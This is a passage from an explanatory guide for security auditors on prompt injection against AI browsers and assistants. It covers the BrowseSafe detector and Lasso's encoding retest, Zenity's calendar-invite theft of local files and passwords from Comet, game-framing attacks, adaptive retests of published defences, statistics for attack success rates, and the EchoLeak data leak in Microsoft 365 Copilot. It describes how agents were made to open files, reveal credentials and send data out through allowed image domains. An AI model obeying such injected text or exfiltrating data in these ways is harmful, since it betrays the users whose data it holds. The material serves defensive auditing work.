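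False alarms matter as well, because one task may involve dozens of pages. The balanced accuracy implies that BrowseSafe wrongly flagged about 1.7% of harmless test pages. If an agent read 50 harmless pages and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.983⁵⁰ ≈ 58%

Ordinary pages may contain fewer distractors than the benchmark does, so the rate could be lower in actual use. Perplexity could also set the detector to flag fewer pages, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

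BrowseSafe scored higher than the general-purpose models it was compared with. The best of those, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 score of 0.863. BrowseSafe was also much faster, taking less than a second per page. But it was trained on pages made by the same process as the test pages, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training.

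The team held parts of the data out of training to test how well the detector handled unfamiliar attacks. Its F1 score rose to 0.935 on new websites, but fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page. Because attackers choose where to put their text, 0.788 may be the best guide to how the detector would perform against a determined attacker.

The detector also doesn't cover images. PPC Land reports that on 1 October, the day before Comet became free to all, Brave found that the assistant would obey nearly invisible text in a screenshot. Brave's demonstration used faint blue text on yellow. Willison wrote on 21 October that Brave's post didn't make clear whether anyone had fixed the problem. An auditor relying on the BrowseSafe benchmark a month later would have had no test for this attack.

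### Lasso's retest of BrowseSafe

Perplexity published the detector for anyone to use and told developers that they could "immediately harden their systems" with it. Lasso, a security company, downloaded the detector and attacked it. *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025) reports that the detector marked 36% of Lasso's malicious inputs as safe.

*Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports a test of the BrowseSafe detector. The testers used Lasso's software to disguise known malicious requests in various ways, then put each version inside HTML, the code of a web page, to match the detector's training. The detector missed requests in Base32 (a way of writing data with letters and digits), the NATO phonetic alphabet and Pig Latin, but consistently caught those in hexadecimal. BrowseSafe classifies text without decoding it, but the agent's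 model may then decode the text and follow it.

Lasso sells competing protection for AI applications, so it benefits from showing that a free detector isn't enough. The 36% figure also depends on Lasso's mix of attacks, and including more Pig Latin would have raised it. Dror and colleagues overstate their case when they write that Perplexity's benchmark results imply that none of these attacks should have worked. The detector had missed nearly 16% of the benchmark's attacks, and these encodings weren't among the 11 attack types in the benchmark.

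More importantly, Lasso tested the detector alone, with no agent behind it. An encoded instruction does harm only if the detector passes it, the model decodes and obeys it, and nothing blocks the resulting action. Suppose the detector passes 36% of attacks, the model obeys 20% of those, and a confirmation prompt stops half of the resulting actions. The attack success rate for the whole application would be

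0.36 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 3.6%

These last two shares are invented, and finding Comet's real rate requires testing the browser. An auditor should record the result at each stage, since a low overall rate might depend entirely on one control.

In TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026), Oxenberg, one of the testers, gives a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two sets of results. He says that internal benchmarks usually contain attacks the developer already knows, and that these fixed tests lose value once attackers can study them. He recommends decoding text and simplifying the HTML before the detector sees it. Ordinary code can do this, and an auditor can check it by sending every test attack in both plain and encoded form.

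Encoding can also hide stolen data on its way out. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, quotes an account of CometJacking, an attack by the security company LayerX. The attack got Gmail and calendar data past Perplexity's checks by making Comet encode it before sending it to an outside server. A filter on outgoing data therefore needs the same decoding step.

Zhang and colleagues describe BrowseSafe more cautiously than the announcement does, as one component of a larger system, which might also examine the agent's tool calls. Lasso's result supports their description and is evidence against using the detector on its own.

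### Local files and stored passwords

On 22 October 2025 the security company Zenity reported a way to steal files from a user's computer. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions far below the visible details. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent follows the instructions to an outside site, which leads it to open local files and send their contents to the attacker. In one version Comet displayed a warning after sending the data, and in another it displayed none.

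Zenity had extracted Comet's system prompt and copied the format that Perplexity used for internal reminders. Trail of Bits had found in April that the agent would often obey fake system instructions, and the technique still worked six months later. This is the clearest evidence that Perplexity's early repairs did not fix the underlying weakness, although Zenity's version was more elaborate and targeted different data.

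On 23 January 2026, Perplexity supplied a fix that was stronger than a detector. It changed the browser's code to block the agent from opening local file addresses, regardless of the model's output, while still letting users open them by hand. Zenity retested the browser four days later. The original attack failed, but the agent could still reach the files by writing the address with a different prefix. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it on 13 February, 114 days after the first report.

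A rule in code can therefore fail too, but an auditor can list every way of writing an address that the browser accepts and try each one. Brave's July demonstration also used an unusual spelling of an address to get around an existing login on Perplexity's site, so any such test should include alternative spellings.

The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Zenity also found a way to make the agent open the user's 1Password account, read stored passwords and, in a more serious version of the attack, take over the account. The 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and logged the user in to the web version automatically. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) notes that the agent used access the user already had and didn't exploit the password manager directly.

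Perplexity and 1Password announced their partnership in September 2025, five months after the Trail of Bits audit in April, so the audit could hardly have covered the finished integration, which gave attackers a new and valuable target. Some of the protections also require users to change their settings, so an auditor can't assume that every installation has them.

### New routes in 2026

In June 2026 LayerX reported another attack, which it named BioShocking. The attack makes a browser agent act as if it were playing a game with its own rules, and the agent then ignores its usual restrictions. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) names Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas among the affected products. All six tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most of their makers hadn't fixed the problem by 30 June, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing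 passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026).

Zenity's earlier attack had also presented the search for files as a game, and Perplexity had stopped it by blocking access to the files. That block doesn't protect passwords or e-mails that the agent can reach through a website. A regression test for Comet should therefore try the game framing on every kind of data the agent can read, not just local files.

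In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. A detector that checks only what web pages and tools return might miss this attack because it starts inside the browser. Trail of Bits treated the user's machine as a single trust zone in its threat model. An auditor updating that model in late 2026 would have to add a boundary within that zone, between the agent and the extensions installed beside it.

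## Twelve published defences retested with stronger attacks

Other defences had done much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own before BrowseSafe did. In October 2025, 14 researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a retest of 12 other defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original developers had reported rates near zero. They presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. The defences stayed the same and the attacks changed, so the retest is useful to an auditor mainly as a comparison of test methods.

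### The defences and the attackers

The table groups the defences by how they work. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which type is best.

| Type | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers, reminders or tuned instructions to the model's input | 95% or more in most tests of Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% for RPO |
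| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers; every case tried for StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Has a separate detector check the text | 90% to 94% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel; 76% to 95% for MELON |

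MELON, in the last row, runs the model twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If both runs produce the same tool call, the fetched text probably caused it.

The automated attackers used the same kind of loop as the Gemini team's. One used the model's internal gradients to choose changes. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five tries for each task, and gave it the method section of the paper describing the defence. The third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task, and against the filters it also received the detector's confidence score. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

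More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can exploit the scoring. One attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything useful about the defence.

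### Static and adaptive results on AgentDojo

The clearest comparison uses AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, chat and travel tasks. Nasr and colleagues selected 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They first tried the benchmark's standard attack text, then the adaptive search. The table shows the share of combinations in which the attacker succeeded against two prompting defences. One is Spotlighting, which also appeared in the Gemini tests. The other, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

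| Model | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, adaptive | Sandwiching, static | Sandwiching, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 0% | 69% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as static attack success rates "as low as 1%" that rose above 95% under stronger attacks. The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against injection, so it reflects two defences working together. The static attack already succeeded more than a fifth of the time on Gemini and ordinary Llama.

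Against GPT-5 Mini, the standard static attack failed every time, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether a defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of combinations without a defence, 69% with Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting may have helped here. They ran one search per combination and say that results vary a lot between runs, so the test is worth repeating.

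Some of the filters also interfered with normal tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without the Protect AI detector and 39% with it.

At least one human contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

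Nasr and colleagues did not retest defences that fix an agent's actions before it reads outside text, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against them.

### Whether real attackers try this hard

The retailer might object that a customer seeking a $60 refund won't train an attacking model. Its mail server might also block someone who sends 800 suspicious e-mails. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits the number of queries in its tests because real attackers pay for access and risk detection.

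Evidence from the open web partly supports the objection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint searched public web pages for hidden instructions, and neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

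Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that an attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone learns the secret. They also don't consider a defence strong if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can defeat it.

Their results suggest that an attacker needs less than the objection assumes. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without information about the defence, and in 95% with information about its design. The contestants weren't told about the defences. A fraudster could also pay for access to the same model, download the same public detector, practise on them, and then send the retailer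 only the finished e-mail.

This reply is convincing about whether a developer should call a defence robust, but it doesn't settle whether the retailer should install one. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, and if most of the retailer's attackers are unsophisticated, a detector could prevent most of its losses. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), people who disagree about whether a defence works are often assuming different attackers. The retailer's auditor could report one rate for a customer who gets ten tries and sees only the replies, and another for an attacker who has a copy of the filter and time to practise.

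### A three-stage test of two filters

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested their own defence in stages. Their Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks against a GPT-4o agent from 58% to zero. It also did well on three other benchmarks, and the abstract describes the combined defence as achieving "perfect security".

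The team then tested stronger attacks on AgentDojo's chat tasks in three stages. The first stage used existing attack texts. The second used seven templates that disguise an instruction as trustworthy background information. In the third, a language model given information about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds. Each later stage covered only the cases where the earlier attacks had failed.

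| Defence | Added by stage one | Added by stage two | Added by stage three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor had reported a rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo as a whole. Most of the damage came from stage two, before the attacker had adapted. A fixed list of attacks can therefore still reveal a lot if it includes unfamiliar ones.

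The stage-three figures aren't directly comparable because the two defences had different numbers of cases left. The adaptive attacker broke about 13% of PromptArmor's remaining cases (3.5 of 28 percentage points) and 20% of the Sanitizer's (17.5 of 87.5). The Sanitizer did much better overall, but attacks still succeeded in 30% of cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the Sanitizer and the attacks on it, so an independent attacker might break more cases.

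Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that faulty scoring could also inflate an attack's success rate. Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

### Pop-ups that hide their destination

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) extended adaptive testing to agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues put ordinary-looking pop-ups on copies of real sites. A pop-up might ask the agent to sign in again, but its button led to the attacker's page or downloaded a file, and the screenshot didn't show the destination.

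The researchers made 180 attack pages for each of two kinds of agent. One kind saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The static attacker used a fixed pop-up, while the adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and had ten tries to improve each page. The team then ran the chosen page three more times, so the reported rate doesn't depend on a single lucky try.

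In the static test, SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, cut the share of runs in which attackers completed their goal against the second kind of agent from 89.3% to 15.9%. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose to 80.6%. The static result depended partly on how the test pages looked, because nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots tended to set off.

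For most of the other defences, the adaptive test added little because the static test had already defeated them. Nine of the 11 defences for the second kind of agent had static rates of 87% or more. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) argues for starting with static tests because a defence that fails against known attacks can be judged weak without an adaptive attack. An auditor can save money by running the static test first and moving to the adaptive one only if the defence passes.

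Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each attack got. In the static test of SnapGuard on the screenshot-only agent, the agent reached the attacker's landing page in 76.7% of the runs that included one, but never interacted with it. Attackers completed their goal in 24.3% of all runs, always through a direct download that needed one click. Any of these three figures (76.7%, 0% or 24.3%) could appear in a report as the "attack success rate".

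Pages that had worked against one model were reused unchanged against agents running two other models, and compromised them in 84% to 95% of runs on average. An attacker could therefore practise on one agent and use the same page against another, which supports the reply to the objection about access.

Retraining a detector on the attack pages cut their success rate to zero, but the new detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. The team compared that zero with rates from the static test, so it is weak evidence of how well the new detector would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

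### How much a clean result can show

The calculation that gave the retailer's auditor an upper bound of about 1% after 300 failed e-mails works for any number of attempts. If n attempts all fail, the upper bound at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper bound, so an auditor who wants a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes. One success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

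At a true success rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. So even if 300 test attacks all fail, which gives an upper bound of 1%, an equally persistent attacker could still have a 95% chance of breaking the application.

These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Test attacks often aren't independent, because automated tools repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the attacks found by each of two published tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst of three later tests, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks and the model trained on the smaller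 set in 11. The researchers think the larger set contained many rewordings of a few tricks. They saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups, though 40 tasks is a small sample.

If the auditor's 300 e-mails use only six techniques, each reworded 50 times, and the technique alone determines whether an attack works, the test has only six independent observations and the upper bound is 39%. The auditor would notice this problem by counting techniques as well as e-mails.

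Repeated attempts at the same task create a similar difficulty. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per task and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 20 tasks, 15 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 38. The upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 8%. If attempts at a task always succeed or fail together, they are worth 20 and the bound is 14%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate the correlation, so a cautious auditor would report the 14% figure too.

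### Why adaptive attackers need a different calculation

The calculation doesn't hold for an adaptive attacker, because the chance of success changes as the attacker learns. In the attack on Data Sentinel, the first texts all failed. The attacking model then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. An upper bound calculated from the early attempts would have been too low for the later ones. Once attackers have a working text, they can also reuse it.

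The contest results look very different when counted per submission rather than per challenge. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants defeated every challenge, but in one, where MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. A low rate per submission may mean only that many contestants were inexperienced or kept sending poor attempts.

In an adaptive test, the auditor should count each whole search as one observation. Suppose the auditor chooses 30 different tasks and starts a new search for each, with a limit of 200 e-mails per search. If every search fails, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks that this attacker could break within that limit is about 10%. The bound doesn't apply to a better attacker or a higher e-mail limit.

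Attacks can succeed much more often with a larger budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had teams of AI agents search for injections together and share notes. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, and in 34% when they used their full budget. The researchers had switched off protections outside the model and given the attackers harmless goals, so these aren't rates of actual damage. By contrast, attacks replayed from Gray Swan's human competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

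The retailer's auditor may not be able to get an attacker this strong. Kurakin and colleagues say that most researchers withhold their attack code and models for fear of misuse, and that the one open adaptive attacker they could reproduce had very little success even against older models. The auditor's search may therefore fail because the attacker is weak. To check, the auditor can run the same search on a copy of the assistant with its defences turned off. If the search fails there too, its failure against the defended version isn't evidence that the defences work.

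*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets through nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, that result would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02%, but they evolved from one another. Because the filter is ordinary code, the auditor can get better evidence by reading it and testing it directly, as with the retailer's $100 refund limit.

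### What a report must state about its rate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately. In their medical analogy, a new treatment isn't shown to be better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. Comparing the attack success rate on one system after a single attempt with the rate on another after 100 attempts has the same fault.

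The retailer's auditor could meet these conditions with entries like those below, for a test in which two of 30 searches succeeded.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | The model release, system prompt, help pages, filter settings and tool permissions on the test date, with a cryptographic hash of each file |
| Attacker's access | Sends e-mails and reads replies; knows how the filter works but can't see its scores |
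| Attempts per task | 30 tasks, with up to 200 e-mails for each |
| Adaptation | A language model revises the attack after each reply and starts afresh for each task; it broke 24 of the 30 tasks with the filter off |
| Scoring | An attack succeeds only if the refund service pays a refund that the returns policy forbids; a person checked every success and a sample of failures |
| Uncertainty | 2 of 30 tasks, or 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 22%, assuming independent tasks |

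The scoring entry has to separate the definition of success from the method used to detect it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this method a judge and warn that it is often an imperfect substitute for the definition. The retailer's refund log works well as a judge of whether the service paid a refund, but someone still has to decide whether the returns policy allowed it.

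## EchoLeak, a data leak found in Microsoft 365 Copilot while in service

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that one e-mail from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. They named the attack EchoLeak. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and thousands of companies were already using it. Microsoft had put several safeguards around the model, each of which would have stopped a simpler attack, but EchoLeak got past all of them.

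### Discovery, repair and disclosure

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Repairing the flaw took longer than that. The dates below come from Goldman's article, the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and the flaw's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (GCVE, 2025).

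| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim builds a working attack and reports it to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix and reserves a CVE number |
| May | Microsoft finds more problems around the flaw and deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim publish |
| 14 June | The US cybersecurity agency CISA records no exploitation |

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix. He said this was partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them.

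EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a unique number. A CVE record normally lists which versions of a program to update, but Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so this record lists no version and customers had nothing to install. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory, gives transparency as the record's purpose. A customer's auditor can't confirm the repair from a version number and has to either trust Microsoft or test for the flaw.

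Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both agreed that the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, needs no account and exposes a lot of confidential data. Microsoft also recorded that the harm extends beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data. The scoring formula adds a figure for impact to one for ease of exploitation, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the harm extends beyond the component:

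NVD: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

Microsoft's view of the harm seems better, since a flaw in Copilot exposed mail and files that belong to other programs. Changing only this assumption in NVD's score would raise it to 8.6. An audit report should therefore give the assumptions behind a severity score as well as the number.

Nobody has reported an attack on a real customer. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the servers, but it didn't say in its statement what it had checked. Aim had also designed the attack so that users would see no sign of it.

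Aim calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything. The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the e-mail, so a test for this flaw needs ordinary questions as well as an attack message.

### The route from the e-mail to the attacker's server

To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's input. An outsider who can't use the company's Copilot can still put text where it searches by e-mailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim made Copilot likely to retrieve such an e-mail. Search systems often split long texts into pieces and index each piece separately, so Aim wrote a long e-mail with sections on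 many workplace topics. A question about any of those topics could then bring up a piece containing the instructions.

The instructions made the model find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in a web address. Aim's early version of the attack displayed this address as a link that the user had to click. The researchers then turned the link into an image, because browsers fetch images automatically and the request includes the address and the data in it.

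The browser blocked images from unknown domains, so the researchers searched the domains that Microsoft allowed. They found a SharePoint service that would forward an image request to an outside server, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation.

| Component | What happened | Control that failed | Audit check |
|---|---|---|---|
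| Outside e-mail | A stranger's message reached the mailbox, with no malware for a scanner to catch | Mail filtering | List everyone who can put text in the mailbox, then send a harmless marked message from an unknown account |
| Retrieval | Copilot put the message in the same input as internal data | Least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the access it needs | Ask 50 ordinary work questions and count how often the marked message and a confidential file enter the same input |
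| Injection classifier | It passed the message, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI | Detection of injected instructions | Send instructions worded as office requests and report the share that the classifier misses |
| Output filter | It removed ordinary outside links but missed another way of writing links and images | Removal of outside links | Feed the filter every link and image format that the chat window can display, without using the model |
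| Allowed Microsoft domain | The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server | The browser's list of permitted image sources | On each permitted domain, look for services that will fetch an address the auditor chooses |

Reddy and Gujral match the steps to controls in NIST's security catalogue, which helps auditors who take their criteria from it. They also rate eight kinds of defence against each step. These ratings are suggestions for what to test, because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, according to their limitations section, although one sentence refers to "our tests".

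### Testing the whole path

If five teams had each tested one of these components, each might have made a judgement that was reasonable only if some other control held. The classifier team might have accepted a few missed attacks, since every classifier misses some. The filter team might have rated the missed format as minor because the browser blocks images from unknown domains. The Microsoft Teams engineers might have found no fault, because their service is meant to fetch outside content for previews.

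Multiplying the results of separate tests wouldn't have helped. If the classifier, the filter and the browser each stopped 95% of test attacks, independent failures would let through

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

or one attack in 8,000. But attackers don't choose at random. The filter and the browser follow fixed rules, so once Aim had found a format and a domain that worked, they worked every time. The attack's success then depended only on retrieval, the classifier and the model.

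*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that parts of an agent system that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Its main example, a dormant instruction that spreads among many agents and later destroys data, is hypothetical, but its method of looking for controls that cut every route is also useful for EchoLeak. Aim had three routes for getting data out, which were a link, an image through SharePoint and an image through Teams. Blocking the Teams service would have left two routes, each needing one action by the user, while a filter that recognised the missed format would have blocked all three.

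An auditor with a test copy of Copilot could check the whole path with harmless data:

1. Put a document containing a unique marker where the test user can read it.
2. Send the test user an outside e-mail whose instructions ask for the marker.
3. Have the test user ask Copilot ordinary questions, some of which should bring up both items.
4. Watch a server that the auditor controls for a request containing the marker.
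5. Save what entered and left each component, whether or not the marker arrived.

The auditor should then repeat the test from later points on the path. Inserting the instructions after the classifier shows what happens when the classifier misses an attack. Writing the model's output by hand, with the marker already in an image address, shows whether data can leave the system, even if the model followed none of the instructions in the test e-mails.

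An attack on the retailer's assistant takes fewer steps, because the attacker is the customer and receives the reply directly. The auditor would put the marker in another customer's order and look for it in the reply. The leak doesn't require a link or image, so Microsoft's output controls wouldn't protect the retailer even if they worked perfectly.

The path test needs repeating whenever a product gains a new data source or way of displaying output. Repairing EchoLeak evidently didn't end this class of fault. In May 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, researchers got files out of Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft agent. The agent could e-mail its own user without approval, and images in those e-mails could carry data out when the user opened the messages. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another leak in Copilot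 that month, and a June advisory from Microsoft with the same title attributed a further one to command injection.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them stops the theft. When Aim published EchoLeak, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) described it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

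Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on the trifecta. It requires human approval or another reliable check if an agent has all three of the properties it lists. It widens external communication to include changing the state of a system, so it also covers attacks that don't steal data.

| Property | Copilot at the time of EchoLeak | The retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reads untrusted input | E-mail from outside the company | Customers' e-mails and delivery notes |
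| Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Mail, files and chats that the user can open | Order records and the refund service |
| Communicates externally | Images that the browser fetches automatically | Replies to customers |
| Changes state | Not needed for EchoLeak | Refunds of up to $100 |

A designer could easily misapply either rule, as Copilot shows. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send e-mail on its own, so a review of its tools might have found no means of external communication. But the chat window provided one by displaying images. An auditor therefore has to consider everything that reacts to the model's output, including the browser.

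The retailer could block data theft by sending only fixed replies with no customer details. The trifecta would then be incomplete, but an injected instruction could trigger an undeserved refund, so the Rule of Two would still require a check.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives an e-mail assistant three ways to comply. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. A support address has to accept mail from strangers, and the assistant needs order records, so the retailer would have to have staff approve the drafts. At 90 seconds each, approving 400 e-mails a day would take 10 hours. The retailer could reduce the work by limiting the assistant to the sender's own orders and asking staff to approve only refunds.

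### Limiting the damage and measuring resistance

Auditors have good reason to check first what a hijacked model could reach. They assume that an attacker writes every word of the model's output, then list the data and actions available to the model and the ways it could send data out. As with the retailer's $100 limit, they can read permissions and network rules and test them directly, whereas published filters failed under adaptive attack. Willison reports that developers usually fix these leaks by blocking the route out, which suggests that they too find this easier than making the model immune.

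But limits on which addresses an application can contact can have holes, and Willison's posts from 2025 and 2026 describe several that resemble EchoLeak's allowed domain. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own domain, and researchers got the agent to upload a user's files there, into the attacker's account. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search or an earlier page had supplied. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links. Salesforce's list of allowed domains included one that had expired, and researchers registered it. An auditor therefore has to attack the limits as well as read the settings.

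Measuring resistance also matters because a hijacked model can do harm through actions it must be allowed to take. It can give a false summary or approve a $90 refund the customer doesn't deserve. Meta says its rule doesn't cover less serious results of this kind.

Human approval is a weak substitute for resistance to prompt injection if people approve everything. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and received one clearly dangerous permission request. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says that auto mode, which checks actions automatically, would have blocked 89% of these requests. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, so if each scenario counts as one independent observation, the 95% upper confidence bound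 on the success rate is about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the task.

It makes sense to first limit what an attack can reach, then measure how well the application resists attacks that could still do harm. The retailer would first confirm that no e-mail can make the application access another customer's order, then estimate how often an e-mail can make it issue an undeserved refund below $100.

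Tight limits make a product less useful. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's e-mail to answer a question about a delivery. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests so that injected instructions can't easily send data out. OpenAI's security chief said it was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functions. Willison praised the design but said its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined attacker.

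### Separating untrusted text from control

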